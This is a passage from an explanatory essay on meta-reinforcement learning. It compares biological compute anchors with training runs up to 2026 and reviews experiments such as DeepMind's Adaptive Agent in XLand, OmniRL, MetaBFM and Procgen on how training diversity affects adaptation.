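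The evolutionary argument is therefore weaker than it first looks, but it still has some value. Much of the luck that can't be ruled out would have come early, before or during the origin of nervous systems. Early luck matters less to engineers because they already have a working substitute for neurons, though it may lack something subtle.

### Easy and hard paths

Even if evolution wasn't lucky, our ancestors' surroundings may have been unusual. Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, takes seriously the possibility of hard paths: training changes a network in small steps that mostly improve its score, and in most environments these steps may lead only to narrow skills. The history of AI gives this view some support. Researchers once expected that chess, Go and StarCraft would require general intelligence, but in each case training produced an agent that was good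 only at the game.

Ngo lists traits and conditions that may have pushed our ancestors towards generality, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers. In a thought experiment about how much these matter, another species gets a brain with as many neurons as ours, without the extra weight or energy use. Its body stays the same, and only its brain evolves for the next hundred million years. Ngo expects that most species would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Solitary animals gain little from language, and animals without hands gain little from understanding tools.

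The small size of the genome may also have helped. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store a response to every situation, so selection had to favour learning. A large network, by contrast, has room to memorise its training tasks, and agents trained on 200 game levels can do this.

Nobody can run the experiment with the enlarged brains, so the argument rests on plausibility. But it matters a great deal for the scale view, because if paths to general intelligence are hard to find, using more computation in the wrong environments would only produce more narrow skills.

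The writer Gwern replied to Ngo that a lack of environments wasn't holding researchers back. Gwern argued that nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator, that no single agent had yet mastered even the standard set of 57 Atari games, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, hadn't completed one full pass through its training text. Ngo asked in response whether researchers would know what to train on if they had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computation.

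Much of that computation has since become available. Training GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and the largest training runs of 2026 took several thousand times as many. The laboratories have answered Ngo's question by training first on text and then on many checkable tasks.

Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, replied in the same thread that evolution had a chicken-and-egg problem with language, because speaking and understanding speech are each useless unless someone else can do the other. Technological societies raise the same difficulty, since there may be no pressure to develop the abilities they need until such a society exists. Byrnes suspected this was why human intelligence took so long to evolve. An artificial agent can start with human language all around it, so it may not need the special conditions that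 got our ancestors past these obstacles. Ngo accepted the point and edited the essay, but doubted that predicting text would be enough to teach reasoning.

### Would people design the inner loop instead?

Byrnes also thought that GPT-3 fell short because of its architecture rather than its environment. On this view, reasoning depends on the learning algorithm, and someone will eventually write one that becomes generally intelligent from the same text. Ngo replied that the environment mostly determines what a network learns. He argued that if a Transformer can predict text well without reasoning, the task probably doesn't require reasoning, and a different network wouldn't learn to reason from it either.

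In *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021), Byrnes used this to object to the whole comparison. Evolution had to search for the brain's learning algorithm, but programmers can write one themselves. On this view, the genome corresponds to a program's source code and a human lifetime to the training run, so no outer loop is needed, except perhaps to tune a few settings.

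The amount of computation required is a good reason to take this seriously. If training one candidate learner takes $10^{24}$ operations, an outer loop that tries a million candidates needs $10^{30}$, while a programmer with the right idea needs to train only one.

However, the history of language models since 2020 fits poorly with Byrnes's objection. They learned to reason while remaining Transformers, with reinforcement learning added after the training on text. They also adapt to examples in their input through a procedure that no programmer wrote. The objection is strongest if procedures learned this way turn out to be limited to well below human learning. It also concerns how to reach human-level generality, so it doesn't undermine the example of evolution. If Byrnes is right, human-level generality may need little computation, but only once someone has the missing idea.

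### The lifetime and evolution anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate the computation needed is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The report used several quantities from biology, called anchors, as guesses at how much computation training a transformative system would take. It measured computation by the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications.

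The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. At about $10^{15}$ operations per second for about $10^9$ seconds, or 32 years, the total is about $10^{24}$ operations. This is a reasonable estimate of the computation needed for training only if the engineers already have a learning algorithm as good as a newborn child's. In meta-RL terms, it includes one run of the inner loop but excludes the outer loop's search for that algorithm.

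The evolution anchor includes the outer loop. It counts the computation in every nervous system from the first animals with neurons down to us. Most of those animals were tiny worms such as nematodes, so the estimate treats the rest as a rounding error, which Astral Codex Ten confirms is fair. In round numbers, the sum is

$$10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second} \times 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{41}$$

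Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation eight years earlier with different inputs. They allowed for $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any time over a billion years. Simulating each neuron with a very simple model, at 1,000 operations per second, would take about $3 \times 10^{44}$ operations in total. More detailed neuron models raise the figure by up to seven powers of ten, and cruder ones lower it by two or three.

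Engineers could surely do better than copy all of evolution. Natural selection wasn't a search for intelligence and often worked against it, since large brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly. Much of the selection went into things like the arms race between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many powers of ten, but they can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25.

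The total could also be higher, because engineers would have to simulate an environment as well as the animals' brains. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* therefore objects to treating the anchor as an upper bound. For example, if each worm's brain takes $10^4$ operations per second and its share of the simulated world takes $10^6$, the total rises from $10^{41}$ to $10^{43}$. Full physical accuracy would take far more computation, though there is no obvious reason an agent would need it to learn general skills.

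The computation needed also depends on how lucky human evolution was. If only one in a million planets that evolve neurons goes on to evolve human-level intelligence, an engineer repeating the process should expect to run it about a million times, which multiplies the computation by the same factor.

### Why longer tasks raise the cost

Between the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra placed estimates based on how today's networks learn. They multiply three numbers:

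$$C = F \times H \times D$$

$C$ is the total number of operations, and $F$ is the number the network performs per second of experience. $H$, the horizon, is the number of seconds of experience needed to determine whether a change was an improvement. $D$ is the number of $H$-second stretches of experience needed, which grows with the size of the network.

Training computation grows in proportion to the horizon. Suppose a network performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and needs $10^{13}$ lessons. Training takes $10^{28}$ operations if each lesson lasts a second, about $10^{33}$ if each lasts a day, and about $3 \times 10^{35}$ if each lasts a year. In RL², the horizon can be as long as a trial, because an early experiment may increase reward only in the last episode. An outer loop that taught agents to learn a trade would need trials that last for months.

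This may be too pessimistic. A language model gets a training signal from every word it predicts, and most of its training has a very short horizon. Yet in November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its tasks, meaning that they complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. So short-horizon training that takes little computation can teach much of what a long task requires. It's less clear that it can teach a model to keep learning over months, since that skill can be observed only over months.

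### The gap in powers of ten

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, give enough detail to estimate the computation used to train their agent, which adapts to new tasks in a simulated world. The largest version trained for 75 billion steps. Its training took about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, based on the team's measurement of operations per step and including the steps spent choosing suitable tasks.

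Companies no longer publish such details for their largest language models, so these figures are outside estimates. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly $10^{27}$. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ for the largest models of 2026 and projects $2 \times 10^{28}$ for 2028.

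| | Operations | Powers of ten from a large 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| The Adaptive Agent, largest version | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | −5.5 |
| Lifetime anchor | $10^{24}$ | −3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10^{27}$ | 0 |
| Evolution anchor, Cotra | $10^{41}$ | +14 |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | $3 \times 10^{44}$ | +17.5 |

Training the Adaptive Agent took 19.5 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's evolution anchor. The computation used to train one large language model in 2026 would be enough to repeat that training about 300,000 times. Laboratories could therefore afford to test meta-RL from scratch at a much larger scale while staying far below evolution's total.

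The largest language models have been trained with a thousand times more computation than the lifetime anchor. Yet even supporters of the scale view concede that these models need far more experience during training than a person does. A lifetime's worth of computation is evidently not enough with known algorithms, so these still need to be improved, either by the outer loop or by the designer.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a gap of 14 powers of ten would take 20 years to close. Better algorithms also get more out of each operation. Counting those gains, Astral Codex Ten reports growth of 10.7 times a year, compared with the 3.6 Cotra had expected. At the faster rate, the gap would close in under 14 years. But the efficiency gains come largely from language models and may not carry over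 to a rerun of evolution.

Energy is a harder limit. Today's AI chips perform roughly $10^{12}$ operations per joule, so $10^{41}$ operations would take more energy than the world would use in 100 million years at its present rate. Copying evolution by brute force is therefore infeasible without enormous gains in efficiency.

Optimists think less computation would be enough. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo imagined giving the researchers of 2020 a trillion times as much computation, or 12 more orders of magnitude. Scaled up by that factor, GPT-3's training run would use about $10^{35}$ operations, a million times less than the evolution anchor. Kokotajlo sketched several projects that researchers could then attempt with existing ideas, including a giant agent trained on a huge library of video games and a simulation of evolution. He thought at least one would probably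 produce transformative AI. His argument doesn't depend on any single project, but if paths are hard, the projects could all fail for lack of the right environment. By 2026, researchers had gained between three and four of the 12 orders of magnitude.

### Starting from human text

Worms' nervous systems performed most of the computation counted in the evolution anchor. A network trained on human text starts with many of the concepts people use, and any computation this saves should be subtracted from the estimate.

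One way to estimate the saving is to suppose that text gives a network as good a basis for learning as our ancestors had when they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. Training would then have to repeat only the last 6 million years of human evolution, or about $2 \times 10^{14}$ seconds. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under $10^7$. At $10^{15}$ operations per second for each brain, as in the lifetime anchor, the total is at most about $2 \times 10^{36}$ operations. This shrinks the gap to the largest runs of 2026 from 14 powers of ten to about nine, before any savings from avoiding the waste in natural evolution. That period also spans only about 240,000 generations, a modest number of updates for an outer loop.

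A supporter of scale can reasonably assume that predicting text also teaches a network most of what the last 6 million years of human evolution added, because text records the products of human minds rather than those of apes. If so, the only computation still needed is for the reinforcement learning that turns a knowledgeable predictor into a good learner, and the gap could be small or already closed.

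The opposite assumption is also reasonable, because text mostly records people's conclusions and leaves out much of the trial and error behind them. Ngo suggests that a model might need thousands or millions of example theories to learn to do science in general, rather than just repeat known theories. Text would save even less computation on physical skills, which animals had hundreds of millions of years to refine and which people rarely put into words. The gap is anywhere from nothing to the full 14 powers of ten, depending on how much of the ability to learn a network can pick up from text.

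## How well do agents trained in simulated worlds adapt to new tasks?

Experiments in simulated worlds test meta-RL without help from human text. The best-known world is XLand, a 3D space that DeepMind built in 2021, in which a program generates both the landscape and the game. A player has a first-person view, moves around, and carries coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one.

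Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents on about 700,000 XLand games. The final agent earned some reward in every held-out level that a person could solve, and it played hide and seek and capture the flag well without training on them. But this mainly tested first attempts, because the agent received a description of its goal but no reward signal during play, so it lacked the feedback that RL² learns from. It could learn a new task much better with another 100 million steps of training, which took about 30 minutes and changed its weights.

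DeepMind's next agent, the Adaptive Agent or AdA, learned within a task. It was the largest direct test of meta-RL of its time.

### Tasks with hidden rules

For AdA, DeepMind added rules to XLand that replace some objects with others when a condition is met. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and leave a purple cube. XLand can hide a whole rule, an object in it, or the relation that triggers it, and the agent has to discover what is missing by experimenting.

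In one task, the agent must hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects the agent needs. A wrong guess can make the attempt unwinnable. When the attempt ends, the world resets, but the agent keeps its memory and can try something else. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA had one to six attempts at each task during training.

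To build a task, the program picks a goal and then a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. It adds up to ten useless objects and some dead-end rules, which put an agent that triggers everything at a disadvantage.

Goals and rules can combine in at least $10^{40}$ ways. AdA's training pool paired 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, each a goal with its rules, to make 25 billion tasks. Those 25 billion tasks therefore contained at most 500,000 different sets of rules. An attempt takes at least 75 steps, so the 100 billion training steps allowed at most 1.3 billion attempts, enough to cover only a small part of the pool. At AdA's rate of 7.5 steps per second, the training steps amount to about 420 years of play.

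### Memory, curriculum and distillation

The core of the method was RL². *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* credits AdA's success to three additions.

One was a better memory. The recurrent networks of 2016 had to compress everything they had seen into a fixed set of numbers. AdA used a Transformer, which stores a record of past steps and looks up the relevant ones, and its memory reached back about 1,800 steps. A plain recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt in XLand, but adding a similar lookup mechanism recovered most of the Transformer's performance. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) takes the same approach with language models by putting the transcript of all earlier episodes in the model's input.

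The team also needed a curriculum, because most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Their best method kept an archive of 1,000 promising tasks and trained the agent only on those. It judged a task by how wrong the agent's own predictions were:

$$\left|\,r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - v_t\,\right|$$

Here $v_t$ is the total future reward the agent expects at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward it then receives, and $\gamma$ is the discount. Suppose the agent expects 10 points, receives 1, and now expects 5 more. With a discount close to 1, the error is about 4, which suggests the agent still has something to learn. The method averaged this error over the last attempt only, since surprises in earlier attempts are a normal part of exploring. New tasks with larger errors replaced the tasks in the archive with the smallest errors. This worked much better than random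 selection, and the tasks in the archive became more complex as the agent improved, although the method did not explicitly favour complexity.

The third addition was distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. For its first 4 billion steps, AdA learned partly by imitating a smaller agent the team had already trained. In a comparison on two-player tasks, a Transformer with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. With a small teacher, the large network clearly did better. The team suspects that agents learn poor representations early in training, and that starting afresh with a teacher avoids this.

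More computation alone would therefore not have turned the RL² of 2016 into AdA. A larger recurrent network trained on random tasks would probably have failed. But all three additions were known methods by 2026, so AdA doesn't show that anything is still missing.

### What "held-out" meant

The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks generated by the same program as the training tasks. They checked that no test game appeared in training, and they used new landscapes. But the shapes, colours, relations, physics and controls were all familiar from training, and the rules formed the same kinds of chain.

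AdA never had to interpret a new sense or control a new body. Hoppmann and Scholz note that researchers generally assume all tasks in a distribution share one observation space, so the input always has the same format.

AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of these tasks. The largest gain came between one attempt and two, but AdA kept improving up to 13 attempts, more than twice the most it had in training. In the black cube task, it tried combinations until one worked and then repeated the solution more efficiently. After eight attempts, it did nearly as well as a version fine-tuned on the test tasks. A separate agent trained partly on cooperative games adapted in almost 90% of two-player tasks, and pairs of these agents learned to divide the work.

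AdA's exploration was less sophisticated. Although it was given the number of attempts in advance, it scored the same on its first attempt whether it had one attempt or eight. An ideal agent would sometimes give up early reward to learn something useful for later attempts. The team couldn't tell whether XLand tasks rarely require this or their training method had discouraged it.

### The comparison with people

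The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to 100 people. The people first practised on 23 tutorial tasks to get used to the controls. Each person then played every test task with a set number of attempts, between one and eight, which gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of attempts.

AdA and the human players both improved with more attempts. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, particularly over the first few attempts. This is strong evidence that a meta-RL agent's inner loop can learn as fast as people do within a simulated world in which it has trained extensively.

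AdA's result is weaker evidence of human-level learning in general, because AdA had centuries of practice in XLand while the people had a short tutorial. People do bring a lifetime of handling real objects, but AdA's preparation fitted the test much more closely. The team also chose some of AdA's training settings by comparing agents on these same hand-made tasks. AdA never trained on the tasks, but this may have raised its scores a little. The people also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

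The main comparison uses median scores, which can hide complete failures. In one task, the player must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object, which people could do but AdA couldn't. Tasks that require using an object as a tool were extremely rare in AdA's training.

Neither further training nor teaching solved the problem. The version of AdA fine-tuned on the hand-made tasks failed too, and so did AdA after an expert had taken control for the first attempt and shown it the solution. (AdA had its own successes where people failed, on a task with eight objects crowded on a high plateau, probably because it required very precise control.)

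Demonstrations did help in another task, where the player sees a yellow cube and must later choose the path on the right to reach it. AdA tended to go left, towards a black cube, apparently because of a bias from training. After one demonstration, it went right. This pattern fits the Bayesian account of meta-RL, in which evidence can shift an agent's belief among the possibilities covered in training but can't add new ones.

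### What larger networks and task pools improved

AdA's scores rose steadily with the size of the network. If $s$ is the score, with 1 as roughly the best possible, and $N$ is the number of weights in the Transformer, the results approximately follow a power law:

$$1 - s \approx c\,N^{-a}$$

The constants $c$ and $a$ depend on the test. If $a$ were 0.3, a network ten times larger would halve the distance to a perfect score. The trend was steeper when the agent had more attempts, so size helped adaptation more than it helped first attempts. The trend was also especially clear on the harder tasks in the test set. However, the networks ranged only from 6 million to 265 million weights, a factor of 44, which is a narrow basis for predicting how a much larger agent would perform.

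These comparisons gave every network the same number of training steps, although each step takes more computation in a larger network. When the team instead gave each network the same total computation, the best had 57 million weights. The largest completed only 5 billion steps, against 97 billion for the smallest. The team suspected that inefficient use of the hardware exaggerated the computation needed to run large networks. When the team counted only the computation used to update the weights, larger networks still did better, but by less.

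A longer memory also improved scores, even with the same amount of computation. Surprisingly, it helped even in tests that fit entirely within the shorter memory. The number of practice attempts in training mattered more. Agents trained on at most six attempts stopped improving after 13 attempts. Agents trained on up to 24, with memory extended to match, kept learning through sessions of over half an hour.

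Enlarging the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion improved scores for networks of the same size. The larger of two networks gained more, probably because it had overfitted the smaller pool. But the team increased both the number of worlds, from 4,000 to 50,000, and the number of games, from 50,000 to 500,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new landscapes from that of new rules.

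Another experiment suggests that landscapes matter a great deal. The team trained some agents on 50,000 games in a single empty room, with 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects to keep the number of tasks high. Among these agents, performance fell as networks grew beyond 42 million weights. Agents trained in 4,000 varied worlds kept improving up to 75 million weights, the largest size tested. The two groups had different teachers, which may explain some of the difference, but the result indicates that having many tasks doesn't make up for having simple ones.

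These results support the scale view within XLand, but they don't show whether a larger network or task pool would have solved the tool task, because the scaling tests used tasks from the training distribution.

### Alchemy and the case for fine-tuning

AdA's success was unusual. In 2021, Jane Wang and colleagues released Alchemy, a game in which the player uses potions to make stones more valuable. A hidden chemistry, which changes every episode, determines what each potion does. According to AdA's developers, who borrowed from Alchemy when they designed their rules, a meta-RL agent with a small Transformer did only marginally better in Alchemy than a random heuristic. AdA's results make it plausible that the earlier agent needed a better curriculum and more training, but they come from a different game.

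In 2022, Mandi, Abbeel and James raised a more fundamental doubt, about whether meta-RL works better than ordinary training on many tasks followed by fine-tuning. They compared the two on Procgen, Atari games and simulated robot tasks, testing on entire games or skills left out of training rather than on new variations of familiar tasks. In these tests, fine-tuning did as well as meta-RL or better, and it was simpler and generally needed less computation.

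This is evidence against the idea that learning to adapt is a skill that transfers easily to new kinds of task. But these benchmarks offer few distinct tasks to train on (Procgen has 16 games), and an agent can hardly learn a general learning method from so few examples. The study is therefore better evidence about the narrow task distributions of the time than about what a broad one could achieve.

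### Rule-based tasks on a grid

Few groups could repeat an experiment of AdA's size. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes AdA as a rare exception in a field that mostly studies toy problems, because it took a team of developers and a commercial game engine. Later projects have mostly used worlds that take fewer resources.

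Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, moved XLand's goals and rules to a flat grid. They trained agents on 28,876 tasks and recorded over 100 billion steps of the agents' learning, using 50,000 hours of GPU time. They then trained Transformers on the recordings with algorithm distillation, in which a network learns to predict an agent's next action as the agent gets better at a task. The hope is that the network will reproduce the improvement and not just the final skill.

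The results were modest. On 1,024 unseen tasks, a network trained on a simpler companion dataset raised its average reward from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. The agents recorded in that dataset had finished at about 0.9 on their own tasks. A network trained on the main dataset improved faster but ended at a similar level. A second method failed even on the simplest tasks.

The test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they were no further from training than AdA's were. The network performed poorly even on its training tasks when they involved many rules, so its main problem was learning from the data rather than generalising. It also learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning in the outer loop, so its failure is only weak evidence against meta-RL.

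### Randomised worlds

*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent, OmniRL, on tasks with almost no familiar structure. Each task is a table of up to 128 numbered states and five actions. A program randomly sets where each action leads and what reward follows, while making the most valuable states hard to reach by chance. Because the program has the whole table, it can calculate the best action in every state, and OmniRL learns to predict that action from its experience so far.

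The researchers then tested OmniRL on standard small problems it had not trained on. In one, a player crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. On a scale where random play is 0% and optimal play is 100%, OmniRL reached 99.8% in about 300 steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that the researchers tuned for the task, took 23,600 steps to reach 95.3%. When the ice was slippery, OmniRL still learned much faster but levelled off at 79.5%, while Q-learning eventually reached 96%. The type of random world used in training also mattered. The same method trained on an older type scored 0% on a pendulum problem, where OmniRL scored 73% to 92% depending on the strength of gravity.

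The frozen lake differs more from OmniRL's training tasks than AdA's test tasks did from AdA's training tasks, because no one designed OmniRL's random tables to resemble the lake. But the lake can still be written as such a table. The pendulum moves continuously, so the researchers had to divide its motion into 60 states by hand, and they found that OmniRL worked properly only with suitably adjusted rewards. *ICR-RL* (2025), which proposes a rival method, objects that OmniRL can't handle continuous environments directly and depends on massive specialised training.

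The most informative experiment varied the number of training tasks while keeping the number of recorded sequences at 128,000. Improvement means the percentage drop in prediction error as the agent gains experience of a task.

| Training tasks | Best improvement on unseen tasks | Steps to 80% improvement, familiar tasks | Steps to 80% improvement, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | 880 | not reached |
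| 1,000 | 38.0% | not reached | not reached |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

When trained on 100 tasks, the network apparently memorised them and only had to recognise which one it was facing. It was fast on those tasks but almost useless on new ones. When trained on 128,000 tasks, it could no longer rely on memory and learned each task from experience, which took about six times as long on familiar tasks.

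Wang, Shao and colleagues call this slower adaptation a tax on generality and recommend judging agents by their final performance. That is reasonable when comparing algorithms, but human-level generality requires speed as well as breadth. Training on random tables can't give agents knowledge of the real-world regularities that let people learn quickly.

### Physics puzzles designed by people

Kinetix, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues released in 2024, has more realistic structure. It generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. An agent trained on these tasks could solve some unseen human-designed levels on its first attempt, including versions of classic control problems. These levels were designed with more purpose than the random ones it had trained on, but had the same physics and form of goal. Fine-tuning the agent on a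 difficult level worked much better than training a new agent, and sometimes succeeded where the new agent failed completely. Kinetix is good evidence that broad training produces a useful starting point, but it did not test whether an agent can learn with its weights fixed.

### Rewards that never occurred in training

A meta-RL agent can also fail in a familiar world when somebody asks it to do something new. If every task in training rewarded walking, the agent has no reason to notice that the reward now favours crouching. Grigsby and colleagues addressed this with MetaBFM, which combines meta-RL with a behaviour foundation model. Such a model learns without rewards to pursue a wide range of possible objectives. It describes each state $s$ by a list of learned features $\phi(s)$, and assumes that any reward is a weighted sum of them:

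$$r(s) \approx \phi(s)^\top z$$

The vector $z$ contains the weights, and the model learns a policy for each value of $z$. Given some examples of rewards, it finds the $z$ that fits them best and follows the matching policy. If the features included a robot's height, a reward for crouching would give height a negative weight.

These models normally work in only one environment. MetaBFM adds a memory for identifying which environment the agent is in, and it also trains on ordinary rewards where they are available. At test time, the user can either let it follow rewards like an ordinary meta-RL agent or fit a new $z$.

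In one experiment, the agents trained on 10,000 variations of a simulated walking body and received rewards only for walking. They then received unseen bodies and rewards for walking backward, crouching, or walking in a crouch. The ordinary meta-RL agent failed to follow the new rewards. MetaBFM learned from them and kept improving well beyond the two episodes it had in training. In a simpler navigation problem, it trained on three episodes at a time but, when tested, was still improving after 20. AdA had needed to train on longer sessions to keep learning for longer.

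MetaBFM had more trouble acquiring new skills. On MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, it matched ordinary meta-RL on the 45 training tasks but failed to generalise to the five held-out ones in every setup tested. It did get better at reaching hidden target positions in all 50 environments, but the researchers had chosen targets it already visited when exploring, so this required only familiar movements. MetaBFM had just 45 tasks to learn from, so it remains unclear whether training on thousands of manipulation tasks would be enough.

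## How varied must the training environments be, and where could they come from?

How many tasks an agent needs to train on depends on how the tasks differ. AdA trained on 500,000 games built from the same few ingredients, and MetaBFM trained on 45 robot skills. A program can generate more instances of one kind of task, such as new mazes, or more kinds of task, such as mazes, card games and cooking. Researchers know a fair amount about the effect of adding instances but much less about the effect of adding kinds, which matters more for human-level generality.

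### How many instances an agent needs

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In each game, a program generates the layout of every level and sets where and when objects appear. The researchers trained each agent for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels of one game, then tested it on new levels of the same game.

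Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing that gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because a large set contains a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones.

In another experiment, agents had to complete the levels in a fixed order, much as in an ordinary Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels in most games. But shuffling the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing of general use.

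Most Procgen levels require little memory, so these results show how well a fixed skill transfers. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning instead, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was defined by a hidden list of eight numbers. A Transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and one output. It had to predict each output, which was the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus some noise.

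The researchers drew $M$ lists at random and trained the network only on those. They then compared it with two ideal predictors. One has memorised the training lists $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$ and averages them according to how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} P\!\left(w^{(i)} \mid \text{examples}\right) w^{(i)}$$

The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for any list:

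$$\hat{w} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs seen so far, $y$ holds the outputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The training lists don't appear in this formula, so it works equally well on those lists and new ones.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new lists. With more tasks, it gradually moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of each task made the network more like the memoriser until the number of tasks passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more examples moved it towards ridge regression instead, and it became nearly optimal on lists it had never seen.

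This complicates the Bayesian account of meta-learning. For any finite set of training tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest expected training error, so the network could do well on new lists only by failing to reach that optimum. Training a smaller network for four times as long did not change its threshold. Imperfect training can therefore make a learner more general, but not reliably.

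The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks with 8 hidden numbers, $2^{15}$ with 16 and $2^{16}$ with 32, or about 2,000 tasks for each hidden number. This is encouraging for the scale view, because the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list of hidden numbers, while the threshold grew only in proportion to it. On the same trend, tasks that varied in 1,000 independent ways would need about two million training tasks. But real environments don't vary along independent dimensions, so that figure is only an illustration.

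Larger networks had a higher threshold, up to a point. This fits the experiment in which AdA's developers trained agents in a single empty room and the largest ones did worse. A network that can memorise more seems to need more varied training to stop it from memorising.

Raventós and colleagues call their test tasks fundamentally new, which seems too strong. Every test task was a linear regression problem whose hidden numbers came from the same distribution as those in the training tasks. The network learned to interpolate between the tasks it had seen, but it didn't have to discover that the output might depend on the inputs in an entirely different way.

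### What counts as a new kind of environment

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things researchers can increase: recordings of play, goals within a world whose rules stay fixed, and worlds with different rules. The rules are the available actions, how the world responds to them, what the agent observes, and what feedback it gets. By this standard, new Procgen levels are closer to new goals in a fixed world, because each game's rules stay the same.

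They also propose a measure of how much two environments $E$ and $E'$ differ:

$$d(E, E') = \max_{\pi}\; D\!\left(P_E^{\pi},\, P_{E'}^{\pi}\right)$$

$P_E^{\pi}$ gives the probability of each possible sequence of actions and observations when an agent follows policy $\pi$ in $E$ for a fixed number of steps, and $D$ measures how much two such distributions differ. The distance between two environments is the largest difference produced by any policy in a chosen test set. If the distance is zero, no test policy can distinguish the environments, however different their code is.

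This distance measure usefully excludes superficial variety in the code, but it doesn't distinguish new kinds of environment from new instances of the same kind. A world with slightly stronger gravity is at a nonzero distance from the original, even though an agent hardly needs to learn anything new there. For meta-RL, a better measure would be how much practice in one environment speeds up learning in the other.

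AdA's larger task pool added new games, but they all used the same types of rule. None of these experiments shows how many kinds of environment an agent must train in before it can handle a new kind.

### Procedural generation and regret

Procedural generation, the method behind Procgen and XLand, takes less computation than any other source of environments. Procgen runs thousands of steps per second on a single processor core. Because the rules are explicit, researchers can reproduce a level exactly, change one rule at a time, and check that the rewards are correct. But the program varies only what its designers chose to vary. All 16 Procgen games have the same 15 actions and the same small image format, so training on more levels would not teach an agent to use a new control.

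Most generated levels are also too easy or too hard to be useful. Many curricula therefore select levels by regret, the amount by which the agent falls short of the best possible score. *TRACED* (2025) writes it as

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*) - U_\theta(\pi)$$

where $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for that level. If the best score is 10 and the agent averages 2, its regret is 8. On an impossible level even the best policy gets nothing, so the regret is zero. This is the advantage over simply choosing levels on which the agent scores badly, which would fill the curriculum with impossible ones.

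Since nobody knows the best policy for a complex level, trainers have to estimate regret. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) explains that a method called PAIRED trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' scores as the estimate. Prioritized Level Replay, which AdA's developers adapted, needs only one agent. A common version of its estimate averages the amounts by which results exceed the agent's predictions, since these suggest that the agent has underestimated what is possible.

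*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes a robust version of the method, which works like this:

1. Decide at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. For a new level, generate one at random and let the agent play it without updating the weights. Estimate its regret from the result.
3. If the estimate beats the lowest one in the store, swap the new level in for that one.
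4. For a replay, choose a stored level, train the agent on it, and update the estimate.
5. Go back to the first step.

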